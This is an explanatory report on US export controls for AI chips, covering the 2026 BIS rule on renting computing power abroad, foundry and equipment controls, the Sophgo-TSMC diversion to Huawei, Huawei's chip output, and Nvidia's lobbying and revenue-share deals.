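A customer who rents computing power abroad can carry the training data out and bring back only the finished model. In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with 15 hard drives each, the Wall Street Journal reported. Their employer had rented about 300 servers in Malaysia. The drives held 4.8 petabytes of training data, which would have taken months to send over the internet without attracting attention. The company planned to bring home only the finished model, which is thousands of times smaller than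 the data.

The next table compares four of these deals with the limit BIS adopted in November 2026, a combined TPP of 12,000,000. It treats every chip as a B200, with a TPP of 36,000, which is too low for the GB300s. The Datasection figure includes all of the company's chips.

| Customer | Provider and place | Chips | Combined TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Nscale, Norway | 2,000 | 72 million | 6 |
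| INF Tech | Indosat, Indonesia | 2,300 | 83 million | 7 |
| Tencent | Nscale, Indonesia | 6,000 | 216 million | 18 |
| Tencent | Datasection, Japan | 15,000 | 540 million | 45 |

All four are far above the limit. Two of the chip sites are in Norway and Japan, which belonged to the allied group under the AI Diffusion Rule, so that rule's national caps would not have applied to them.

### How BIS came to regulate renting

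Export law covers things that cross a border or change hands, but a chip in Norway stays where it is when a company in Shanghai rents it. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not apply to providing computing capacity over a network and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

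The new section 744.24, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), leaves most of that position in place. It requires a license to supply chips to a data center that will rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, but not to rent out the chips themselves. The requirement applies anywhere outside the United States if the supplier has "knowledge" of the intended use. A company that ships servers to Nscale in Norway now needs a license if it knows that ByteDance will use enough of them.

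A data center operator could evade a rule like this by buying chips to serve European customers and switching to Chinese ones a month later. BIS also covers later changes of use, because its regulations already define a "transfer (in-country)" to include a change in an item's use within a foreign country. Starting to serve Chinese companies above the limit counts as such a transfer even if the chips stay where they are, so the data center's owner or operator needs a license. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original export.

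For this control, BIS also removed the usual "de minimis" exemption, under which a server made abroad can fall outside US jurisdiction if American parts make up only a small share of its value. Without the exemption, the server is subject to US jurisdiction however small that share is.

For the limit itself, BIS used the TPP formula. The number of H100s that reach it is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

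A data center can thus rent out 757 H100s without a license, enough to fill 94 servers of eight, but 758 have a combined TPP of 12,000,656 and require a license. Because BIS fixed the limit in TPP, it will allow fewer chips as chips get faster.

The limit applies to a single data center or to several "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work over a network as if they were one. An operator therefore can't stay below the limit by splitting Tencent's chips between two buildings that work together. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power for Chinese customers from the rest.

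BIS reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case. A Chinese subsidiary seeking to buy the same chips still faces a presumption of denial, so renting remains the easier lawful way to use them, though how much easier depends on what BIS approves. Remote access was already a concern in the January 2026 license terms in the Federal Register, which require Chinese buyers of H200-class chips to screen their customers so that forbidden parties can't use the chips over a network.

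### The five countries

The November rule also requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the commerce secretary can add others after consulting the State Department or the National Security Council. This revives the AI Diffusion Rule's idea of controlling chips by country, but for five countries instead of most of the world and without a cap.

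Companies based in the United States and their foreign subsidiaries don't need this license. In return, exporters have to file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep sending chips to its data center in the Malaysian state of Johor, while a Malaysian competitor there has to apply for a license and wait. The security argument for the exemption is that Washington can punish an American company much more easily than a shell company in Kuala Lumpur. The exemption also gives American cloud companies a large commercial advantage, but it doesn't let them rent to Chinese companies above the limit, because section 744.24 applies to them as well.

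Both license requirements can apply to Nscale. Because the company is British, new chips for its Indonesian site need a license even if every customer is Indonesian. If Tencent is to use 6,000 of those chips, they also need a license because of the customer. New chips for ByteDance in Norway need a license only because ByteDance is the customer.

Malaysia has a lot to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts data center and cloud investments at 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) for the first nine months of 2026 alone and sees a risk to projects that depend on Chinese demand. Shares in the Malaysian company MN Holdings fell by as much as 19 percent during trading on November 17 as investors reacted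 to the rule, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

Malaysia's government has mostly cooperated. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on November 18 that data centers should comply. His ministry sought clarification from Washington, planned to notify 117 approved projects of the requirements and was looking into alleged re-exports, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported calls for better guidance for companies on the licensing requirements.

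Two weeks later, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from other countries, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This distinction doesn't fit the rule very well. American firms are the ones BIS exempts from the country requirement, and the restrictions apply to the chips, whoever invests in the data center. A Chinese investor can still build a data center in Johor, but Malaysia can't give it the right to buy Nvidia's chips.

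Malaysia can decide how much to help American investigators. BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status in its export control system. The import restrictions are probably the most serious of these threats for Malaysia, because it exports so much to the United States.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures but did not specify them (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

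### Services that already existed

Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions."

This is an unusual sanction, and BIS may have chosen it because the agency's legal position is weak. A data center that keeps serving ByteDance after the rule has not received a chip or changed how it uses the ones it has, so it is hard to say which export, re-export or transfer would have needed the license. BIS can still deny that data center more chips. That may work better than a fine against a company like Nscale, which needs a steady supply of new Nvidia hardware to stay in business.

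BIS also took a position on whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers had been lawful. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's assertions "significant but contestable". They matter to anyone who built a data center for a Chinese tenant, because a company can face penalties for an old violation even if it complies with the new rule.

The 2009 and 2014 opinions give the operators a strong defense. Wiley concludes that before November 2026 US export controls did not bar data centers from offering remote access to customers in places that could not receive the chips. BIS describes section 744.24 as "a logical extension of existing controls", which suggests that the earlier controls did not cover these deals.

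BIS could base a narrower case on the headquarters test, which applies to chips that are "for" a Chinese company. If an operator orders 2,000 chips for one Chinese tenant, which then has sole use of them for the chips' whole working life, the operator has arguably bought them for that tenant, even though it still owns them. The argument would be much weaker against a cloud company that rents servers by the hour to thousands of customers, a few of them Chinese. Companies have until January 19, 2027, to submit comments, four weeks before the 90 days end.

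### Splitting a contract

The limit applies to each data center or linked group of data centers, so a Chinese company could try to rent 757 H100s from each of 20 unconnected providers. That would give it 15,140 H100s without any single provider exceeding the limit.

This would work well for running finished models, because each user's request can go to any of the 20 sites and the sites don't need to exchange anything. The main drawbacks for the customer would be more paperwork and higher prices, since small contracts rarely get the best terms.

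Training one model across the 20 sites is much harder, because the internet is far slower than the links inside a data center. Developers can make the slow connections tolerable by letting each site train alone for hundreds of steps before it shares its results, though this lowers the model's quality somewhat. But if the customer connects the sites this way, BIS could argue that the sites have become linked data centers. The providers might not know about the connection, and without "knowledge" they would not be breaking the rule.

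A single site below the limit is still worth something. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, in about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, and an H800 does arithmetic as fast as an H100. On 757 H100s, the same training would take about five months:

2,800,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,700 hours ≈ 154 days

That model was two years old when the rule appeared, and the largest models now take far more computing power. A cluster of 757 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, which is typical of a well-run training program, performs about 9.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a year. It would need more than ten years to reach the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The limit therefore seems low enough to prevent frontier training at a single site while leaving room for research and smaller models.

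It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers at one data center. In explaining the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If a data center rents 500 H100s each to Baidu and Tencent, each customer is below the limit, but together they are above it. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and how it adds up computing power as key subjects for comments.

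### Chips in the United States

The rule may leave a larger gap inside the United States. Section 744.24 covers exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. Shipping a server from a factory in California to a data center in Virginia is none of these, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent that server without triggering the new requirement. Wiley, more cautiously, finds that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access without entirely overturning it.

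American clouds are less attractive for training a model, since US authorities can demand their records and quickly cut off a customer. Other controls, such as the ban on supporting military intelligence, still apply. Even so, it would be odd for the United States to police Chinese customers more strictly abroad than at home.

Congress could close this gap by regulating remote access directly. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 to extend export controls to remote access, arguing that renting chips through the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the existing restrictions. The bill has passed the House, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but like the Chip Security Act, it will lapse if the Senate does not approve it by January 3, 2027. The law would also give BIS a stronger legal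 basis for regulating services abroad, because BIS would no longer have to treat a new tenant as a kind of transfer, and its authority over existing services would not depend on whether the data center's operator wants more chips.

### Knowing the customer

All of this assumes that the provider knows who is renting. BIS requires data centers and chip exporters to look into their customers' direct and indirect owners. This would have been easy for Nscale in the case of ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary, because the subsidiary was its biggest customer by far, but it was much harder for outsiders. Morales found that Nscale's filings for an American stock market listing did not mention ByteDance directly, and that a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

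Small customers and resellers are harder to check. The rule covers indirect access, so a data center operator is supposed to ask whether a Singaporean cloud company that rents 1,000 of its chips will sublet them to someone in Shenzhen. The cloud company can lie, and an operator that hands over whole servers sees little of what runs on them or who has logged in. IP addresses don't help much, because anyone can route a connection through a third country.

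BIS made the task harder with an exemption for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose what an online store or a social media app shows each user. According to EconoTimes, customers must use the computing power only for that purpose, and reporting requirements apply. The exemption spares a large and fairly harmless business. But ByteDance, which owns TikTok, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems, and the chips that train them can also train language models. To tell which kind of model a customer is training, a provider would have to inspect the customer's programs, which customers generally don't allow, or infer the use from patterns in network traffic and power consumption.

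BIS has too few officers to inspect the world's data centers, so it will mostly rely on the providers' answers. A big provider planning a stock market listing has good reason to answer carefully, unlike a company recently founded to buy chips for a hidden customer.

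## Blacklisted firms, front companies and chip manufacturing

A hidden customer is often a company on the Entity List that orders through an unlisted subsidiary or business partner. BIS needs a committee vote to add a name to the list, while anyone can register a new company within days. In March 2023 BIS listed Inspur Group, one of China's largest server makers, but not its subsidiaries. The subsidiaries could still buy the American parts that other Chinese companies could buy, until BIS listed six of them two years later.

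The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei designs the Ascend line of AI chips but needed a foundry to make them. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. A year later, BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign foundries make for Huawei with American equipment, and TSMC stopped shipping to the company in September 2020. After that, TSMC would accept an order for Ascend chips only if it didn't know they were for Huawei.

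### Sophgo's order at TSMC

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, opened Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a die from TSMC. TSMC alerted the US government. The die matched a design that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain, a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. Reuters reported that month that TSMC had halted shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly.

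A large order from Sophgo would probably not have looked strange, because the company was affiliated with Bitmain, which designs cryptocurrency mining chips. These chips use advanced manufacturing processes and sell in huge numbers.

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had all of them. He cited government sources. SemiAnalysis put the number at 2.9 million, and Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND estimated nearly 3 million.

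Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 910C, joins two such dies in one package. According to Allen, about three quarters of the chips survive that step, so Huawei's dies would yield between 750,000 and 1.1 million finished chips. A 910C performs around 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500, or 79 percent of an H100's. Together, the finished chips would match the arithmetic speed of 590,000 to 860,000 H100s, at least four times the median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China in 2024.

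The US acted quickly against Sophgo and TSMC, but the dies stayed in China. In November 2024 the Commerce Department sent TSMC a letter ordering it to stop shipping Chinese customers certain AI chips made with 7-nanometer or newer processes. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List, in a rule that named 14 organizations in China and two in Singapore. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. That would fit SemiAnalysis's estimate that the silicon had cost about $500 million, since BIS can fine a company twice the value of a transaction. TSMC said that it was cooperating and had not supplied Huawei since September 2020.

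### The presumption of January 2025

A foundry knows little about the chips it makes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted in its January 2025 foundry rule that contracts can forbid a foundry from analyzing a customer's confidential design file, and that the chip's speed is hard to work out even from the file. The foundry also often delivers bare dies, which another company packages with memory.

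Until then, BIS had told foundries to be suspicious of products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. It now acknowledged that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits in 3A090. Nvidia's L4, for example, has about 36 billion transistors, but its TPP of 1,936 and performance density of 6.6 put it in the stricter tier, 3A090.a. A customer could also order a die just below 50 billion transistors and have someone else build it into a larger product.

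BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company wants to ship a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process or newer, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for a data center. A customer can't lie to the foundry about the process, because the foundry runs it. The nanometer figures are names for generations of manufacturing technology and no longer correspond to any measurement on the chip. The 16- and 14-nanometer generation dates from about 2015.

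The rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption. The table shows them along with the November 2026 changes, which apply to designers in China and certain other countries.

| Who vouches for the chip | Condition in January 2025 | Since November 2026 for designers in the affected countries |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | The US government has approved it, or it temporarily counts as "authorized" | Still available, but closed to companies with a Chinese parent |
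| The foundry | It packages the chip itself outside China and attests that the transistor count is below the limit | Closed |
| An approved packaging company | It attests that the transistor count is below the limit | Closed |

BIS started with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Tesla and Taiwan's MediaTek. Until April 13, 2026, most other designers based in Taiwan or in countries that cooperate with the US on export controls counted as authorized if their foundry reported on them to BIS every quarter. After that date, a designer had to apply for approval, and its authorization lasted 180 days from the application. The foundry also had to fill out a questionnaire about each authorized customer, with questions such as whether a freight company was the final destination and whether anyone seemed to be paying too much.

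A company that nobody has vetted depends on the transistor count. The limit is 30 billion for everything in the package, so a designer can't get below it by spreading the circuits over several dies in the same package. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS calculates the count as follows:

approximated transistor count = transistors per square millimeter that the process allows × die area

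The formula gives the number of transistors that would fit on the die, whether or not the designer used the space. A foundry can calculate this number without opening the design file. TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits about 91 million transistors per square millimeter, so a die reaches the limit at about 330 square millimeters.

The rule would very likely have stopped Sophgo's order. The main die of Huawei's original Ascend 910 measured about 456 square millimeters, or roughly 41 billion transistors by this formula. That is below the old warning level of 50 billion but above the new limit. Sophgo could not have become an approved designer either, because BIS excludes companies with a parent in China. BIS argued that such companies could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

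### What BIS changed in November 2026

The count covers one package at a time, which left a loophole for front companies. According to a Korean trade newspaper article, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), BIS wanted to stop Chinese investors from setting up companies in Southeast Asia that split a design into pieces below the limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. One earlier sign of this approach came in January 2025, when the South China Morning Post reported that TSMC had dropped a Singaporean customer, PowerAIR, after a review prompted by the Huawei case.

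Since November 19, 2026, a statement from a foundry or packager can no longer overcome the presumption if the chip's designer is in China, Russia or another country for which BIS requires a license for advanced chips. These countries include Singapore, Malaysia and the three others that the same rule added. The location of the designer's ultimate parent also matters, according to Morrison Foerster. A Singaporean designer without Chinese owners can still ask the US government for approval, but a Chinese designer can't, so it apparently has no way left to overcome the presumption.

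This affects many chips that have nothing to do with AI. Within days, TSMC had reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, including 16- and 14-nanometer chips for phones, televisions and cars, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. Under the old version, such chips had an easy way out. TSMC's 16-nanometer process fits about 29 million transistors on a square millimeter, and a die can measure at most about 858 square millimeters:

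29,000,000 × 858 ≈ 25 billion

A single 16-nanometer die can't reach 30 billion transistors, so the foundry's attestation was close to a formality. Restricted AI chips are also hard to make at 16 nanometers. Nvidia's V100, the leading AI chip of 2017, was made with a refined version of the same process. With a TPP of 2,000 and a performance density of about 2.5, it would be exempt under today's limits.

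The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it needed the change to oversee companies that use advanced production in third countries. That is a good reason to scrutinize an unknown designer in Kuala Lumpur that orders 5-nanometer dies, but a weaker one to delay television chips for an established company in Shanghai. BIS could avoid such delays by excluding single-die products made on the oldest processes. For now, the change will probably send Chinese designers to SMIC, China's largest foundry, where they will compete with Huawei for production capacity.

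Samsung and five smaller Korean companies are among the 24 approved packagers. 이 expects them to lose business, because their attestations mainly served small and medium-sized designers that had never obtained approval of their own.

### The 50 percent rule

The foundry rule covers manufacturing. In September 2025, BIS tried to restrict affiliates' purchases of finished goods with a rule that extended the restrictions on a listed company to any company it owns by half or more, directly or indirectly. The rule added together the stakes of all listed owners, so if Huawei held 30 percent of a chip designer and SMIC held 20 percent, a supplier would need a license to sell to the designer, under the stricter of the two owners' restrictions.

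Under this rule, Inspur's majority-owned subsidiaries would have been restricted on the same day as their parent. The rule also shifts a lot of work from BIS to exporters, who have to find out who owns each customer and who owns those owners. Many Chinese companies don't publish this information. If a blacklisted company holds a minority stake in a customer, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and look into it.

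An owner can avoid the rule by cutting its stake to 49 percent or having a friend hold the shares. More importantly, a front company need not share an owner with the company it serves. Nothing public suggests that Huawei owned half of Sophgo, so the rule probably would not have stopped the largest known evasion of this kind.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of a trade truce in which China eased its restrictions on rare earths. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the delay as part of the truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China responded by extending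 the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American organizations for another two months.

The 50 percent rule will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again. Until then, a listed company's restrictions don't apply to its subsidiary unless BIS names the subsidiary separately, as it did in November with Megaspeed's apparent affiliates. Because the extension is short, exporters have to keep their ownership checks ready for a rule that the two governments may trade away again. The extension also gives Chinese companies time to rearrange their shareholdings.

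### How SMIC makes advanced chips with older machines

Without TSMC, Huawei depends on SMIC. The most advanced foundries print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, using machines that only ASML makes. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. SMIC uses older machines, which shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a thin layer of water.

The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on its numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects:

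smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

In a single exposure, the distance from one line to the next can't be less than half the wavelength divided by the aperture. The best DUV machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometers and have an aperture of 1.35, so the lines they print must be at least about 72 nanometers apart. On a 7-nanometer chip from TSMC, the finest wires are 40 nanometers apart and the ridges that form the transistors are about 30 nanometers apart. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers and can print such patterns directly.

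SMIC gets around this with multiple patterning. It prints lines 80 nanometers apart, coats their sides with another material and removes the original lines. This leaves two coatings for each original line, so the new lines are 40 nanometers apart. Repeating the process halves the distance again. More exposures then cut the lines to length. TSMC made its first 7-nanometer chips without EUV in 2018, so the method was well proven by the time SMIC adopted it.

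In 2023 TechInsights found a 7-nanometer SMIC chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, and in December 2025 it found a chip made with a newer SMIC process in the Mate 80 series. The newer process packs transistors more densely than SMIC's 7-nanometer process, but considerably less densely than the 5-nanometer processes of TSMC and Samsung.

Each extra step takes time on an expensive machine and adds a chance of error, especially if a new exposure doesn't line up exactly with the previous one. These errors lower the yield, the share of dies that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield on its latest AI chips had reached nearly 40 percent, up from 20 percent a year earlier. The newspaper had reported in 2024 that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for comparable processes.

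Large dies suffer most. If defects fall randomly on a wafer (the disc of silicon on which a foundry makes its dies), the share of good dies is

yield = e<sup>−defect density × die area</sup>

Sources usually give the 910B's die area as about 665 square millimeters. A yield of 40 percent then implies 0.14 defects per square centimeter. At the same defect density, about 86 percent of the dies for the Mate 60 Pro's processor would work, because each covers only about 107 square millimeters. SMIC can therefore make phone chips at a high yield and still lose more than half of its AI dies to defects.

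A wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 square millimeters. If the 40 percent yield refers to single dies, 32 of them work. Each 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for 16 chips, of which about 12 still work after packaging.

### The controls on equipment

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the December 2024 rule to keep SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers from expanding this kind of production. It added more types of chipmaking equipment to the control list and wrote new foreign direct product rules for such equipment, which cover some machines only because they contain chips made with American technology. It also confirmed that a software key, the code that unlocks or renews a program, needs the same license as the program itself. Otherwise a Chinese designer could have kept renewing chip design software it was no longer allowed to buy.

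The strictest of the new rules applied only to 16 organizations that BIS marked on the Entity List, so a listed organization could try to avoid it by setting up a new company under another name. Six weeks later, in the foundry rule, BIS extended it to any factory that makes advanced logic or memory chips, as long as the seller knows what the factory does. Setting up a new company no longer avoids the rule if that company runs the same kind of production line.

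The foundry rule also restricted equipment that improves the resolution of older DUV machines or helps them align successive exposures more precisely. Multiple patterning depends on that alignment, so upgrading an older machine could have been almost as useful to SMIC as getting a newer one.

American rules alone can't do this, because ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron, another of the largest equipment makers, is Japanese. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands began requiring licenses for ASML's better DUV machines that September, and a year later took over licensing of two older models that the United States had already restricted.

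The Dutch and Japanese controls are mostly lists of products, while the United States also has end-use controls, so an American company can't sell even unlisted equipment to a factory it knows makes advanced chips. A Japanese competitor may be able to sell the same factory an equivalent machine. BIS left equipment shipped from Japan and the Netherlands out of its new foreign direct product rules, trusting the two governments to apply their own controls. ASML can also still service many of the machines it has sold in China, while Americans generally can't support advanced Chinese factories.

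The House committee's report on equipment makers put the five largest companies' sales to China at $38 billion in 2024 and called for the allies to align their rules. The security and commercial case for this is strong, because when only American companies obey a control, they lose sales and China can still get the equipment. But the Dutch and Japanese governments would give up a large share of their companies' revenue, and China can retaliate against both countries.

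The United States has also tightened controls on foreign-owned factories in China. TSMC's plant in Nanjing, which makes 16-nanometer and older chips, could receive American equipment without individual licenses until the end of 2025. I-Connect007's *TSMC and South Korean Rivals Lose U.S. Fast-Track Export Privileges for China* (2025) reported that the United States revoked this permission days after revoking Samsung's and SK Hynix's. The United States then gave the companies annual licenses, which let the plants keep running but also let American officials refuse renewal each year.

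In the long term, China plans to build its own machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a working prototype of an EUV machine, built with the help of former ASML engineers. It had not yet produced chips. The government aimed for it to do so by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

### The controls on memory

A 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The December 2024 rule restricts such memory if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimeter of the stack's area. Even HBM2E, the older type that Chinese companies were hoarding that year, exceeds this limit. It transfers about 460 GB/s from roughly 110 square millimeters, or about 4.2 GB/s per square millimeter.

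BIS exempted memory that a manufacturer had already packaged with a processor, since the rules for the processor cover the whole product. This exemption let Nvidia go on selling the H20, but it also created another workaround. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that a supplier had used weak solder to mount Samsung's memory next to a cheap, simple chip, so that the buyer in China could remove the memory and use it for AI chips.

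The rule also restricted equipment for factories that produce advanced DRAM, the memory chips that manufacturers stack to make HBM, to keep China from making HBM itself. BIS based its first definition of advanced DRAM on an industry roadmap's dimensions for a theoretical chip. Real chips of the same generation were less dense, so the definition exempted some factories that BIS meant to restrict. In January 2025, BIS lowered the density at which a chip counts as advanced from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter, raised the limit on memory cell size to match, and added a test for the vertical connections that make stacking possible.

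### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Estimates of Huawei's output differ mainly in what they count. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Huawei would ship about 805,000, most of them with dies that TSMC had made for Sophgo. Kessler's figure makes more sense as an estimate of what China could produce by itself, while SemiAnalysis's is the better guide to how many chips Chinese customers could buy.

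Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for all its Ascend chips. At 12 finished chips per wafer, the 910Cs would take about 50,000 wafers a year, or 4,200 a month. Analysts estimate that SMIC can process several times that many wafers for 7-nanometer chips. Huawei's phones and other Chinese AI chip designers need part of that capacity, but wafer supply alone doesn't seem to rule out the plan.

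Memory may be the tighter limit. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had stockpiled 13 million memory stacks before the controls, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. If all the chips in the estimates for 2025 and 2026 were 910Cs, they would need about 11.2 million stacks, and the stockpile would be nearly gone by the end of 2026. Actual consumption is probably somewhat lower, because the 910B uses fewer stacks. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 910Cs.

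Huawei has started to design its own high-bandwidth memory. The specifications of its Ascend 950PR, announced in September 2025 for release in early 2026, suggest how much performance it has had to give up. The chip's memory runs at 1.6 terabytes per second, half the speed of the older 910C's. The chip performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 8,000, about a third less than the 910C's. However, a smaller chip with less demanding memory is easier to produce in large numbers. Huawei planned to raise the memory speed to 4 terabytes per second in a later version, the 950DT.

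Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips for that year had, in total, about 5 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's. He expected the share to fall to 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia would improve its chips and expand production faster than Huawei. A breakthrough at CXMT or another order like Sophgo's could make the 2027 figure too low.

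## Lobbying, licenses and payments to the US government

Redesigned chips, stockpiles, front companies and rented data centers are ways to work around the rules, but a vendor can also ask the government to change them. Nvidia succeeded twice in 2025, first for the H20 and then for the much faster H200, and both times the government wanted a share of the sales. Jensen Huang, who ran the company until November 2026, did much of the lobbying himself.

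### The H20 ban and its reversal

The license requirement of April 9, 2025, left Nvidia with H20s that few customers outside China wanted, since they could buy faster chips. Nvidia first warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold H20s and parts it had promised to buy. The actual charge was $4.5 billion because Nvidia could reuse some materials. A few months later, Nvidia sold about $650 million worth of H20s to a customer outside China. AMD expected to lose up to $800 million on the MI308, its chip for the Chinese market.

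Nvidia lobbied the government before the notice arrived. NPR reported on April 9 that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, President Trump's Florida club, where a seat cost $1 million. The notice came the same day, so the report was either mistaken or soon out of date.

In May 2025, Huang called the export controls a failure. He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years and that the restrictions had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. The fall in market share is weak evidence of failure, because the controls are supposed to reduce American sales. Huang's argument depends on how far Chinese chips replace the American chips that the controls block.

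Huang met Trump on July 10, 2025. A few days later, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licenses for the H20, and AMD received a similar assurance for the MI308. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also linked the decision to a trade deal under which China would resume exports of rare earth magnets.

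These explanations are hard to reconcile. If selling the H20 helps the United States by keeping Chinese developers dependent, Washington should want to sell it whatever China does about magnets. If the sales were a concession in return for magnets, officials presumably thought they would do some harm to US security. Both may have played a part, but if the second did, China can bargain over the controls.

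### The 15 percent payment

In August 2025 Trump said he had asked for 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China and that Huang had talked him down to 15. AMD agreed to pay the same share of its revenue from MI308 sales there. Trump called the H20 obsolete, which is a fair description of its use for training, but the chip can match the H100 at running models.

The Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State." The Supreme Court used this clause in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) to strike down a harbor charge on exports. The charge was only 0.125 percent of the cargo's value, but the Court held that it was a tax because it depended on that value rather than on the exporter's use of the harbor. A payment of 15 percent of revenue looks even more like a tax.

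The government could answer that H20s are not exported from any US state. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and Nvidia can ship them to China without bringing them into the United States. The government could also call the payment voluntary, although a company that can't get a license without paying has little choice.

The Export Control Reform Act is a more serious obstacle. It forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a license application, wherever the chips come from. The government might argue that Nvidia would pay on sales after receiving a license, not for the application. But if officials would have refused the license without a promise to pay, the payment was surely connected to their consideration of the application.

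That August, the White House said the Commerce Department was still working out the arrangement's legality and mechanics. The arrangement would also have been hard to challenge in court, because a plaintiff generally has to show that the payment injured them, and the companies that would have paid preferred to sell chips rather than sue the government.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected for a different reason, warning against a precedent that would give the government an incentive to approve sales of sensitive technology. There is no reason under the security law to charge for exporting a harmless chip. For a dangerous chip, 15 percent of the price is poor compensation, because the payment doesn't make the chip any less useful to the Chinese military.

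The payment on Nvidia's H20 sales would have raised only $9 million, since licensed sales were about $60 million. AMD sold more, with about $390 million in MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025, on which the payment would have been about $58 million.

### The H200 and the 25 percent tariff

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China and that the United States would receive 25 percent. He excluded Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. On the same day, the Justice Department announced its Texas case against smugglers of H100s and H200s.

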